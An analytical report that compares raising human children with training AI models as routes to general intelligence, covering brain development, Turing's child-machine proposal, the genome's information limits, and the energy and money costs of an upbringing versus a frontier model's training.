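# Raising Minds or Building Them: Biological Development and Engineering as Routes to General Intelligence

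## What is being compared, and what exactly is claimed?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including new ones, at about the level of an ordinary adult. This report compares two possible ways of producing it. The biological route runs through conception, pregnancy, childhood and education. It takes around twenty years, has worked billions of times, and doesn't require parents to know how a brain works. The engineering route is to design an artificial system and train it. Researchers have pursued this since the mid-twentieth century and still disagree about whether they are far off, close or already there.

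Some people look at this record and conclude that raising humans is the practical way to get general intelligence, since building a machine that equals them might take centuries. Others reply that machines face different limits from brains and needn't copy them. People on both sides tend to be vague about what they mean by general intelligence and what they want it for.

### What people mean by the term

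If general intelligence means the capacity to learn, a bright six-year-old already has it. Overmann (2026) takes this position in *Creating Intelligence*, a preprint that sets out his own computational theory of mind. He thinks it arbitrary to pick a point on a curve of rising capabilities and call it general intelligence. He says children have the same general intelligence as adults and lack only the volume of training data, so he would measure how quickly a learner picks up any new skill. He allows that a combination of present-day methods may well produce systems that pass tests of adult performance, but he wouldn't count that as success. His distinction between the capacity to learn and adult performance is a real one, though his claim about children is an assertion, and "only" is probably too strong because a six-year-old's brain is still growing.

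If general intelligence means adult performance on tasks, a six-year-old doesn't have it yet and will need another decade or more to develop it. An artificial system that drafted contracts and passed medical exams would do well by this standard even if it learnt slowly and from far more text than any person could read.

The ability to replace human workers is a third standard, and it depends partly on price and quantity. An employer will not replace a clerk with a machine that does the same work at ten times the wage. Generality matters less, since automatic telephone exchanges replaced many operators without being intelligent. So a system could meet this standard for some jobs while failing the other two, or meet the other two and be too expensive to use.

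The definition at the top asks for both learning and adult-level performance, and leaves price out. Price depends on the purpose.

### The four-part claim

The case for the biological route has four parts, which mostly circulate separately, among people who would not all accept the rest:

1. The human brain is the only proven template for general intelligence.
2. Development produces such a brain without anyone understanding how.
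3. Engineering an equal may take centuries.
4. So the biological route is the practical one.

Overmann holds something like a mild version of the premise about the template. He thinks evolution has optimised brains for the traits current AI lacks, above all energy efficiency and continuous learning, and that engineers should study the brain's design. But he concludes that engineers should build a machine on the brain's principles, the opposite of the conclusion in the list, so one can accept the premise and still favour engineering.

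The point about not needing to understand has long been made as a joke, discussed below. A few forecasters do talk of centuries. As for the conclusion, people who dismiss artificial general intelligence as a goal sometimes say that humans are already general intelligences, and that improving them genetically is more promising than machine learning. That is a different proposal from having children and sending them to school.

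Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow as it stands, because it uses the word "practical" without saying for what purpose. A person might have at least three purposes in mind.

One goal is to get one more capable adult, and the argument for raising minds works for that goal. If engineers are centuries away from building a general intelligence, a couple who want a capable adult in twenty years should have a child.

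Another purpose is to get many workers with the same skills quickly. Suppose a country needs a hundred thousand more nurses within two years. Babies conceived today will be too young. If engineers are also centuries away, neither route is practical, and the government will have to retrain or recruit existing adults. (Retraining does use education, the last stage of the biological route, but it adds no people.) In this case the argument's conclusion is false even though its premises are true. The conclusion could also fail because the estimate of centuries is for building a machine equal to a human, and a machine well short of that might still do much of the work. This purpose also changes how the two routes compare in the resources they use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that training a human takes a lot of energy too, but raising one person yields one worker, while a company can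 run many copies of one trained model.

The remaining purpose is to create intelligence beyond the human range. Ordinary development produces people within the human range, more or less by definition, so it isn't a proven template for this purpose. Anyone who wants to go further by biological means has to alter the process, for instance by genetic engineering, and then loses at least some of the advantage of not having to understand it.

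So a person could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion for two of the three purposes. The premises are also less secure than they look in a list.

### "Unskilled labor"

The comparison of human beings with cheap general-purpose machines goes back at least to the early space age. *Servomechanism … mass-produced by unskilled labor*, from Today in Science History, traces one version to "Mechanisms in Anxiety", a 1963 paper by the anthropologist Ashley Montagu in the *Journal of Neuropsychiatry*. Montagu defined man as the one servomechanism that unskilled labour could mass-produce. A servomechanism is a device that steers itself by comparing where it is with where it should be, as an autopilot does.

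Montagu kept using the line. It appears in an essay that Congress printed with its 1965 hearings on the population crisis, and again in the proceedings of a conference on ageing in 1967. In a foreword published in 2000, his wording was "the only 150 pound nonlinear servomechanism that can be wholly reproduced by unskilled labor". In the 1960s he used it to make a serious point, that human beings were too easy to make. The pesticide DDT had cut death rates in many regions, births had not fallen to match, and he was worried about overcrowding.

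The better-known version credits NASA in 1965. Barker, in *The Value of Man (…according to NASA in 1965)*, copies it from the book *Race Against the Machine*. It describes man as a "nonlinear, all-purpose computer system" that weighs 150 pounds, costs less than any other, and needs only unskilled labour for its mass production. This wording turns the earlier complaint about overpopulation into something closer to a sales pitch. Barker cites no NASA document, so the attribution is second-hand, and Montagu's paper is two years older than the 1965 date.

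*Man-Rating the Machines*, a chapter in a history of Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in orbit, describes a 1959 argument over what the astronaut was for. The Army's rocket engineers in Huntsville regarded him as a passenger and wanted an automatic escape system. Most of the aeronautical engineers in NASA's Space Task Group wanted him to fly the spacecraft as much as possible. That January, Homer Boushey, an Air Force general, had argued that piloted craft bring back research data more effectively and more cheaply than unmanned ones, and that the gain in reliability alone would justify carrying a man. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories disagreed, saying that "all we need to louse things up completely is a skilled space pilot" with hands itching for the controls.

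Pierce's word "skilled" points to the weakness in the joke. Unskilled labour makes a baby, but the Mercury astronauts were military test pilots, who had needed schools, universities and years of flight training. Anyone who uses the joke as an argument about cost leaves out that education and training.

### Turing's child machine

Thirteen years before Montagu's paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing based a plan for engineers on the same fact about children. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Near the end of the paper, he asked how to build a machine that would do well at the game.

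He began with the direct method, which is to write the program for an adult mind by hand. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. Turing inclined to the low end and thought $10^9$ would be enough to play the game satisfactorily. He reckoned that he himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write

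$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, which is about right, provided they took no days off and threw nothing away. He thought a faster method desirable.

So he asked how an adult mind comes to be in the state it is in, and named three components:

- the initial state of the mind, say at birth
- the education it has received
- other experience that nobody would call education

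Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He didn't expect the first attempt to be right, so an experimenter would build a child program, teach it, see how well it learnt, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, in which the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can usually think of a change that would help, instead of waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance.

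Turing also considered how to teach the machine. One method was to build it so that a punishment would make whatever it had just done less likely, and a reward would make it more likely. But a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Turing imagined a child who has to learn a poem by guessing the words and being hit for every wrong guess. The machine would need some other channel, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders. He thought it could do without legs and eyes, and cited Helen Keller as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow.

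Turing said he had no very convincing positive arguments for his plan. He had built one simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. The plan depends heavily on his hope that a newborn's brain is like a fresh notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If evolution has already built a great deal into the brain, the child program becomes harder to write, perhaps almost as hard as the adult one. Turing also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, so the plan would save effort only on the programming.

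In the paper, Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This bears directly on the four-part claim because, if he was right, engineering can produce a mind without anyone understanding it, just as biology can. Engineers have to understand the learning procedure well enough to build it, but not what it produces.

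### How engineers train a neural network

An artificial neural network is, roughly, a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters or more. To use a network on language, software first cuts text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists with its parameters by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that might come next.

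Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that really does come next and works out an error, usually

$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right token. At $p = 0.1$ the error is 2.30; at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.69. The program then goes backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it:

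$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is any one parameter and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step on one stretch of text after another, for billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in grammar rules or historical dates, or chooses the value of any particular parameter.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, compare this with Turing's plan and credit him with anticipating a central difficulty of the modern method, that people can guide a system's development while only partly understanding its internal workings. But they also point out that developers give a language model broad capabilities first, by training it on large amounts of text (pre-training), and shape its conduct later, with examples of good answers and rewards based on people's ratings. A human child's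 capabilities and conduct develop together. In Turing's terms, pre-training looks more like "other experience" than education, though the match is loose. It does avoid the problem he raised about the poem, because it supplies the right answer at every token instead of only punishing wrong ones.

Engineers measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second, and people mix up the two surprisingly often. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the corrections. A small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs

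$$6 \times 10^9 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

and a chip that kept up $10^{14}$ FLOP per second would finish in about two weeks.

Using the trained model is called inference. It ordinarily leaves the parameters fixed, and because it skips the corrections made in training, it takes only about two FLOP per parameter per token. Anyone with the parameter file can run as many copies as their hardware allows. A model can use what a user has just typed, but none of it carries over to the next conversation unless somebody stores the text and supplies it again, or does more training. Children don't have a separate period for learning, which is part of what Overmann means when he says that current systems lack continuous learning.

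## How do pregnancy and childhood produce a general intelligence?

A human being starts as one cell and ends up with about 86 billion neurons, the cells that process information in the brain. These neurons connect at roughly 150 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Nobody assembles the brain, and it is in use long before it is finished.

### Before birth

*The Basics of Brain Development* (Stiles and Jernigan, 2010) describes how the brain forms from the third week after conception, when the embryo is a flat oval two cell layers thick. Some cells from the upper layer migrate underneath it, and their signals turn the cells along the midline above them into neural progenitors, the stem cells that will make the brain and spinal cord. Ridges rise on either side of these cells at about day 21, then fold inward and fuse to form a hollow tube. The head end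 closes on day 25 and the tail end on day 27, when the whole embryo is 3 to 5 millimetres long.

The progenitors line the inside of this neural tube. Until about day 42, each one divides into two more progenitors, so their number grows. After that, more and more divisions produce one progenitor and one neuron, and the neuron never divides again. Stiles and Jernigan put the end of neuron production for the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, at around day 108. The adult cortex has at least ten billion neurons, so on this schedule the fetus makes an average of more than 1,700 a second. Other reviews give slower schedules. *Developmental Neuropathology and Neurodegeneration of Down Syndrome* puts the end of production at week 24, about two months later. Doctors often count pregnancy from the last period, roughly two weeks before conception, but that explains only a small part of the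 gap.

New neurons then migrate outward. The early ones travel only a short distance, while later ones climb fibres that the progenitors extend to the brain's outer surface. They build the six layers of the cortex from the inside out, because each wave passes the previous one before a protein called Reelin stops it near the surface. In animals with defective Reelin signalling, the neurons pile up without forming layers. Migration ends at 26 to 29 weeks.

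What a cell becomes depends on where it is, when it was born and which molecules are around it, and no cell needs a plan of the whole brain. Two proteins called Emx2 and Pax6 form opposite gradients along the developing cortex. High Pax6 and low Emx2 produce neurons suited to controlling movement, and the reverse produces neurons suited to vision. When researchers blocked Emx2 in mice, the visual areas shrank and the areas for movement and touch grew. The neurobiologist Susan McConnell and colleagues tested the effect of timing by moving progenitors between brains of different ages. Young progenitors that would have made neurons for the deepest layer instead made upper-layer neurons in an older brain, like the cells around them. Progenitors lose this flexibility as they age, so old ones moved into a younger brain still made upper-layer neurons.

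Once in place, a neuron grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its signals to other neurons. Molecules that attract or repel the axon's tip steer it towards its target. The axons that bring information from the senses reach the cortex in week 22. For about four weeks they connect to a temporary layer of neurons underneath, and then they connect to the cortex itself. The temporary layer later mostly dies off, but without its signals the normal connections don't form.

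Development also produces many more neurons than the brain keeps. Half or more of the neurons in a brain region die, mostly before birth, and the figure reaches 70% in parts of the cortex. Target cells release proteins that keep neurons alive, and the usual hypothesis is that neurons with effective connections take up more of these proteins and so are more likely to survive. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify how many neurons each target needs.

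### From birth to the mid-twenties

A newborn has nearly all the neurons it will ever have, but its brain grows about fourfold in the preschool years and reaches roughly 90% of its adult volume by age six. Stiles and Jernigan warn that the timing of changes inside the brain is uncertain, because the evidence comes mostly from other species, often rodents, and from very little human post-mortem material.

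The brain overproduces synapses and then loses many of them, as it does with neurons. Their number levels off at nearly twice the adult figure, then declines slowly through childhood and adolescence. The timing differs by region. In the part of the cortex that handles hearing, synapses are densest at about three months and the net loss is over by age 12. In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, the peak comes after 15 months and the loss continues into mid-adolescence. These ages are not settled, as Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *In the Light of Evolution*, put the peak for the human neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) in mid-childhood. Experience affects which synapses survive, because incoming signals help stabilise some connections and eliminate others.

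Meanwhile, other cells wrap the axons in myelin, a fatty sheath that makes signals travel much faster. Brain scans show the most obvious changes in the first two or three years, but myelination continues through adolescence.

Some experiences have to come early, during a sensitive period when they shape a part of the brain far more than they would later. In the classic demonstration, from the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of each kitten shut during its first months of life. After they opened the eye, very few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, although the eye itself was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. Surgeons remove dense cataracts from babies early for the same reason.

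In adolescence the cortex gets thinner, starting in the areas for sensation and movement and spreading to the areas that combine information from many sources. Some of the thinning is probably an artefact, because newly myelinated fibres look different on a scan, but Stiles and Jernigan think there is real loss too. Brain development has no clear end date. *Neuroprotection in metabolic syndrome by environmental enrichment* reports that some regions and circuits develop until the mid-twenties or even the thirties.

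### The genome is too small for a wiring list

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which is two bits of information, so the genome can hold at most

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

or a little under 800 megabytes. Now suppose it had to list the brain's connections one by one. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes $\log_2(86 \times 10^9) \approx 36$ bits, and there are about 150 trillion synapses, so the list would need

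$$1.5 \times 10^{14} \times 36 = 5.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

which is about 870,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if every base pair were devoted to the brain.

The exact ratio depends on the assumptions. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) used rounder numbers and got $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Most connections are local, and if each synapse's target were one of only 10,000 nearby neurons, 13 bits would be enough to specify it. The list of connections would still be over 300,000 times too long for the genome. *Lost in translation* cites a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, or about $10^{14}$ bits in total, which is still more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity.

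The egg and the womb also contribute information, but genomes (mostly the mother's) contain the instructions for building them too, so this contribution probably doesn't make the list viable.

The genome of a small enough animal has room for a complete list of the connections between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, about 7,000 synapses, and a genome of about $2 \times 10^8$ bits. A complete table of which neurons connect takes $302^2$ entries, or about 90,000 bits, so the genome could hold it many times over. The wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

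The human genome must instead encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size, although the grid would not be very useful. Zador's more interesting example is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. That rule also fits in a sentence, but it leaves nearly all the work of finding the network to a search.

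For the same reason, the calculation can't tell us how much of the adult brain comes from growth and how much from learning. It also gives Turing's plan less support than one might hope, because the genome can hold up to about six times the $10^9$ binary digits he allowed for an adult mind. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the child program may well be far shorter, but the genome's size doesn't establish that.

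### How much is already there at birth?

Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves very little time to learn. Two closely related species of deer mice dig quite different burrows, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still dug like their biological parents. Zador also argues that evolution often favours innate ability. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Other things being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, as it might where the surroundings change within a lifetime.

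In Zador's view, evolution has given animals strong priors, which are the assumptions a learner has before it sees any data. He compares training an artificial network to evolution and learning combined, because the network must acquire in training both what an animal inherits and what it learns.

Parts of his 2019 essay are out of date. He wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language, but by 2026 he and others were describing language models that pass professional examinations. His point about animals, however, doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

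But the information gap means Zador has to explain how a genome that can't list connections can carry a skill. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Zador, tested whether a small set of rules could do it in artificial networks. A large network did the task, and a much smaller one played the part of the genome. Every neuron in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the entire large network from far fewer parameters.

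The researchers trained the pair in a loop:

1. Train the large network on the task for a few steps.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths.
3. Replace the large network's connections with the small network's approximation, and go back to the first step.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. A large network with random connections scored 10%, which is chance, and about 98% after full training. A "genome" with 322 times fewer parameters generated a network that scored 94% on new images before it had any training of its own. At 1,038-fold compression, the score was 79%. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, 92-fold compression gave a score of 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training. On a video game, initial performance was maintained at up to about 3,500-fold compression.

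So a small genome can encode a skill, at least in this setting. But the human brain would require hundreds of times more compression, and the tasks are simple. The method is also biologically unrealistic, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, because what each large network learns goes directly back into the genome, whereas the DNA that real parents pass on doesn't include what they have learnt.

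Zador had suggested that innate structure is what lets animals learn quickly. Faster learning would interest me more as a check on that idea than as a proof of concept.

In the experiment, starting from a genome mostly did not make networks learn faster. Networks with a genome started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as networks that started from scratch. A genome trained on digits even slowed the learning of a related task, recognising clothes. But when the researchers moved only the lowest layers of the photograph network to reading house numbers, the compressed version learnt faster than a direct copy of those layers.

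Others, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, hold the opposing view that most of the cortex learns from scratch. On this view, the genome builds the cortex's learning machinery and determines what feeds into it, but the cortex starts out with no useful content. Older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, do come with specific programs, including one that determines which muscles contract during vomiting. Byrnes can therefore accept Zador's examples of innate behavior in spiders and colts and still disagree with him about the human cortex.

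One argument for this view is that people can learn rocket engineering. None of our ancestors did anything like it, so evolution can't have prepared us for it specifically. Whatever learns it must rely on very broad assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things, and an algorithm built on such assumptions need not be very complicated. The cortex also looks fairly uniform. Zador himself notes that the wiring for vision and hearing is quite similar, and suggests that a small genome favours generic wiring rules. This suggestion seems only to restate part of Byrnes's case.

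Some evidence from young animals counts against learning from scratch. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. A defender of learning from scratch can reply that the face preference comes from evolutionarily older parts of the brain and directs what the cortex learns from. The rat finding fits either view, since rats have an innate tendency to make maps but learn the maps themselves.

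The success of artificial networks has somewhat strengthened the case for learning. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that one gradual, error-driven way of learning works for language, images and games, which undermines the old claim that such learning is too limited to explain human abilities. He makes the argument conditional on AI being a useful model of human learning, and he grants that these systems see far more data than any person and use algorithms with no known biological counterpart. Their success shows that learning from scratch can go a long way, but not that children learn this way.

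Zador seems clearly right about spiders, and the rocket argument is hard to answer for abstract skills. Language is a harder case because all humans share it, yet it differs in every community. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, much of the newborn brain resembles Turing's notebook, and engineers mainly need a good learning algorithm. If Zador is right, they also need a substitute for what evolution built in.

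### Why childhood takes so long

Synapses develop faster in other primates. In macaques, synapse production peaks in early infancy, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the longer human schedule might help social learning. *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques* compared gene activity in the three species after birth and found an extreme shift in the timing of synaptic development in the human prefrontal cortex. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, showed no such shift, so the delay is not simply part of a general slowing of human development.

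One explanation for why children grow slowly is that their brains use so much energy. In 2014 the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined brain scans with data on children's growth and found that the brain's share of the body's energy peaks in childhood, at about the age when children gain weight most slowly. It looks as if the body can't fuel fast growth and a developing brain at the same time, so it postpones the growth. This evidence is a correlation across ages, and it does more to explain why children stay small than what they gain from the delay.

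Any learner has to divide its time between using what it already knows and exploring, which may turn up something better but uses resources and is sometimes dangerous. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik sees the benefit of childhood as a protected period for exploring, while adults provide the food. In an experiment she ran with colleagues, a toy machine lit up only when particular blocks were on it together. Four- and five-year-olds worked out this unusual rule more readily than university students, who tended to assume that single blocks made the machine light up. This is some evidence for her view, but it comes from one kind of task, and adults are better than small children at most others.

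Infants explore in a rough order. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, describe them as first watching, then learning what their own movements cause, and then running experiments. A child spends months picking things up before learning the word "heavy".

### Children without normal care

Development also depends on other people, and the Bucharest Early Intervention Project measured what happens when they are mostly absent. Around 2000, many young children in Romania still lived in state institutions, where the few staff could give them little individual attention. The project selected 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions in Bucharest, excluding those with serious medical conditions. It randomly assigned half to foster families, which it recruited and supported because the city had hardly any foster care. The other half received care as usual. A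 comparison group of children had always lived with their own families.

At age four and a half, the average IQ was about 73 in the care-as-usual group, 81 in the foster group and 109 among children who had never been in an institution. Because children were randomly assigned to the first two groups, the eight-point difference between them is good evidence that foster care helped. The difference may well understate the benefit, since some of the care-as-usual children later moved to families and the researchers still counted them in their original group. The larger gap with the never-institutionalized children is harder to interpret, because children who end up in institutions may differ from others in their genes or in their mothers' pregnancies.

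Children who moved to foster families before about the age of two tended to do better than those who moved later, which is consistent with a sensitive period. But the researchers didn't randomise the age of the move, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

### What parents can count on

Given a healthy pregnancy and an ordinary family, nearly all children learn to walk, to speak the language around them and to guess what other people want. Their parents don't need to understand how children learn these things. But some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and some children have disabilities that good care cannot remove.

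The process is much less reliable at producing the skills employers pay for. Reading and long division take years of teaching, and plenty of people leave school bad at both. The results also differ from person to person. *Lost in translation* concludes from the information gap that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, and even identical twins, who share a genome, grow up with different wiring and different skills. Parents can be fairly confident that their child will be able to learn nursing, but not that the child will become a nurse.

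## What does it cost to raise a person, and what does it cost to train a model?

On 20 February 2026, Sam Altman took questions on stage in New Delhi while attending the India AI Impact Summit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, his interviewer brought up claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times. Altman answered that training a human also takes a lot of energy. He said it takes "like, 20 years of life" and all the food a person eats in that time before getting smart. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

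Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reports that Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it. On that measure, he said, AI had probably caught up already. He wasn't claiming that a model takes less energy to train than a child takes to raise. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, puts the claim about AI catching up right after the remark about evolution, which makes it sound as if Altman had counted all of human history to reach it.

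Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with human beings. Landymore objected that the food and fuel people use at least keep them fed and warm, and that AI companies don't publish their energy bills, so nobody outside can check Altman's claim. Altman is also inconsistent, because he counts the person's training in his remark about childhood but leaves out the model's in his preferred measure. It is legitimate to count training for both or for neither, but the two methods give opposite answers.

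### The energy to produce one of each

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years that comes to

$$20 \text{ W} \times 175{,}000 \text{ hours} = 3.5 \text{ MWh}$$

where a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a thousand of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill. But a brain can't grow up without a body. A whole adult body uses about 100 watts, which gives 17.5 MWh over 20 years. This is a little high, since small children eat less than adults.

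Pregnancy adds little to the total. The New York Times (2024) reported an estimate of almost 50,000 kilocalories, or 58 kilowatt-hours, from an Australian study led by Samuel Ginther of Monash University. This includes both the energy stored in the baby and the energy the mother spends carrying it. Sadhir (2025), in *Maternal Energetic Strategies During Pregnancy*, gives a higher estimate of 77,000 to 88,000 kilocalories for industrialised countries. *Sex Differences in Energy Metabolism Need to Be Considered with Lifestyle Modifications* cites a range of 30 to 520 megajoules between undernourished and overnourished women. Even 520 megajoules is only 144 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the energy in the food a child eats by the age of 20. Adding Ginther's figure brings the total to about 17.6 MWh.

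For the other side of the comparison, Zador and colleagues say that training a frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes on the order of 50 GWh of electricity. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousand MWh, so

$$\frac{50{,}000 \text{ MWh}}{17.6 \text{ MWh}} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ upbringings}$$

They give no source for the 50 GWh, and it may well be too low for recent models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates 310 GWh for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch starts from 246 million hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia chips that draw up to 700 watts each. It then roughly doubles the power to cover other equipment in the servers, adds a fifth for cooling and electrical losses, and takes three-quarters of the result because chips don't run at peak power throughout training. The figure for chip-hours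 is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the estimate could be well off. If it is right, it equals about 17,600 upbringings.

Newer models have probably used even more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, too little to offset that growth.

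*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) calculates that a human body running at 100 watts uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Leading models can have over a trillion. The comparison is rough because training energy also depends on how much text the developer uses. Still, the energy in one person's food over those years would train only a small language model, which would clearly fall short of a capable adult.

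### What belongs in the sum

These ratios depend heavily on what one counts. Food is a tiny part of the energy that a rich country uses to raise a child. Epoch's inputs put energy use in the United States at 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year for 340 million people, or about 81 MWh per person. Over twenty years that comes to 1.6 GWh, more than 90 times the energy in the food. By this count, Grok 4's final training run used only as much energy as about 190 upbringings.

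That comparison understates the model's relative energy use a bit. The American total includes all the fuel that power stations burn, while Epoch's 310 GWh counts only the electricity that reaches the data centre, and gas generators typically lose half or more of the energy in their fuel. A toddler also uses less than an average share of a country's steel and petrol.

I would leave out both the 100 billion ancestors Altman counts and the food parents eat. Counting the ancestors would make the human total enormous, but a language model learns from text written by humans who are products of the same evolution. That history should therefore count toward both totals, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The same goes for the parents' food, since the engineers who built Grok 4 also ate.

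Failed attempts add much more to the total for a model than for a person. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If xAI resembles them, it spent at least four times as much on compute to develop Grok 4 as it did on the final run. The multiple for energy or FLOP could be lower because, according to Epoch AI, experiments leave chips idle more of the time. Most miscarriages, by contrast, happen early, before the pregnancy has used much energy.

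The 310 GWh excludes the energy used to make the chips. Including that energy would favour the biological route, although only part of it should count towards a single training run, because the chips are used for other work afterwards.

### The energy per answer

Altman's measure starts after all this. In June 2025 he said a ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain at 20 watts uses 0.6 watt-hours in 108 seconds, and a whole body uses it in 22 seconds. So for a question that would take a person five minutes, Altman is probably right that the chatbot uses less energy. His claim has less support for longer jobs. Ostrovsky warns that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use substantially more energy than a chatbot.

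Olin-Ammentorp makes the comparison per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain spends

$$\frac{20 \text{ W} \times 60 \text{ s}}{200 \text{ words}} = 6 \text{ joules per word}$$

He found that 12 language models running on Nvidia chips used less than this. His human figure includes all the energy the brain uses, even for seeing and keeping the heart beating, because people can't switch those off while they talk. But the result is less decisive than it looks, because at 6 joules a word, a person could speak 360 words for the 0.6 watt-hours in Ostrovsky's estimate, and many chatbot replies are shorter than that.

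The models' efficiency also depends on having many users. Moving a model's parameters out of memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself, so a data centre moves them once and applies them to a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as approximately

$$E(b) = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

where $b$ is the number of requests in the batch, $m$ is the energy that each request adds and $k$ is the fixed energy of moving the parameters. A model that serves one person at a time has to spend all of $k$ on that person. The human brain is efficient without any batching, which is just as well, since hardly anyone can hold 25 conversations at once.

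Training energy spreads over users in the same way. Take the 50 GWh figure for training and Altman's 0.34 watt-hours for each answer:

| Answers over the model's life | Energy per answer, including training |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 Wh |
| 100 million | 500 Wh |
| 1 billion | 50 Wh |
| 100 billion | 0.84 Wh |

Suppose an adult works 1,800 hours a year from the age of 20 to 60 and answers ten questions an hour. She answers 720,000 questions in total. Sixty years of food plus the pregnancy come to about 53 MWh, or about 73 watt-hours per answer. The model's energy use per answer, including training, falls to that level after about 690 million answers. Using Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 in place of the 50 GWh raises the number to 4.3 billion. If development took four times as much energy as that final run, the number rises to 17 billion.

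ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If a single model served all of them and each asked one question a week, it would pass 690 million answers in five days and 17 billion in about four months. So a popular chatbot can use less energy per answer than a person, even with its training included, at least on questions that both can answer equally well. A specialised model with a few thousand users would probably never answer enough questions to do so.

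### Money

Epoch estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million. Multiplying the run's 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour gives this figure, and so does adding the wear on purchased chips to the electricity bill. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million of the total, based on 310 GWh at Epoch's range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of the rest pays for hardware.

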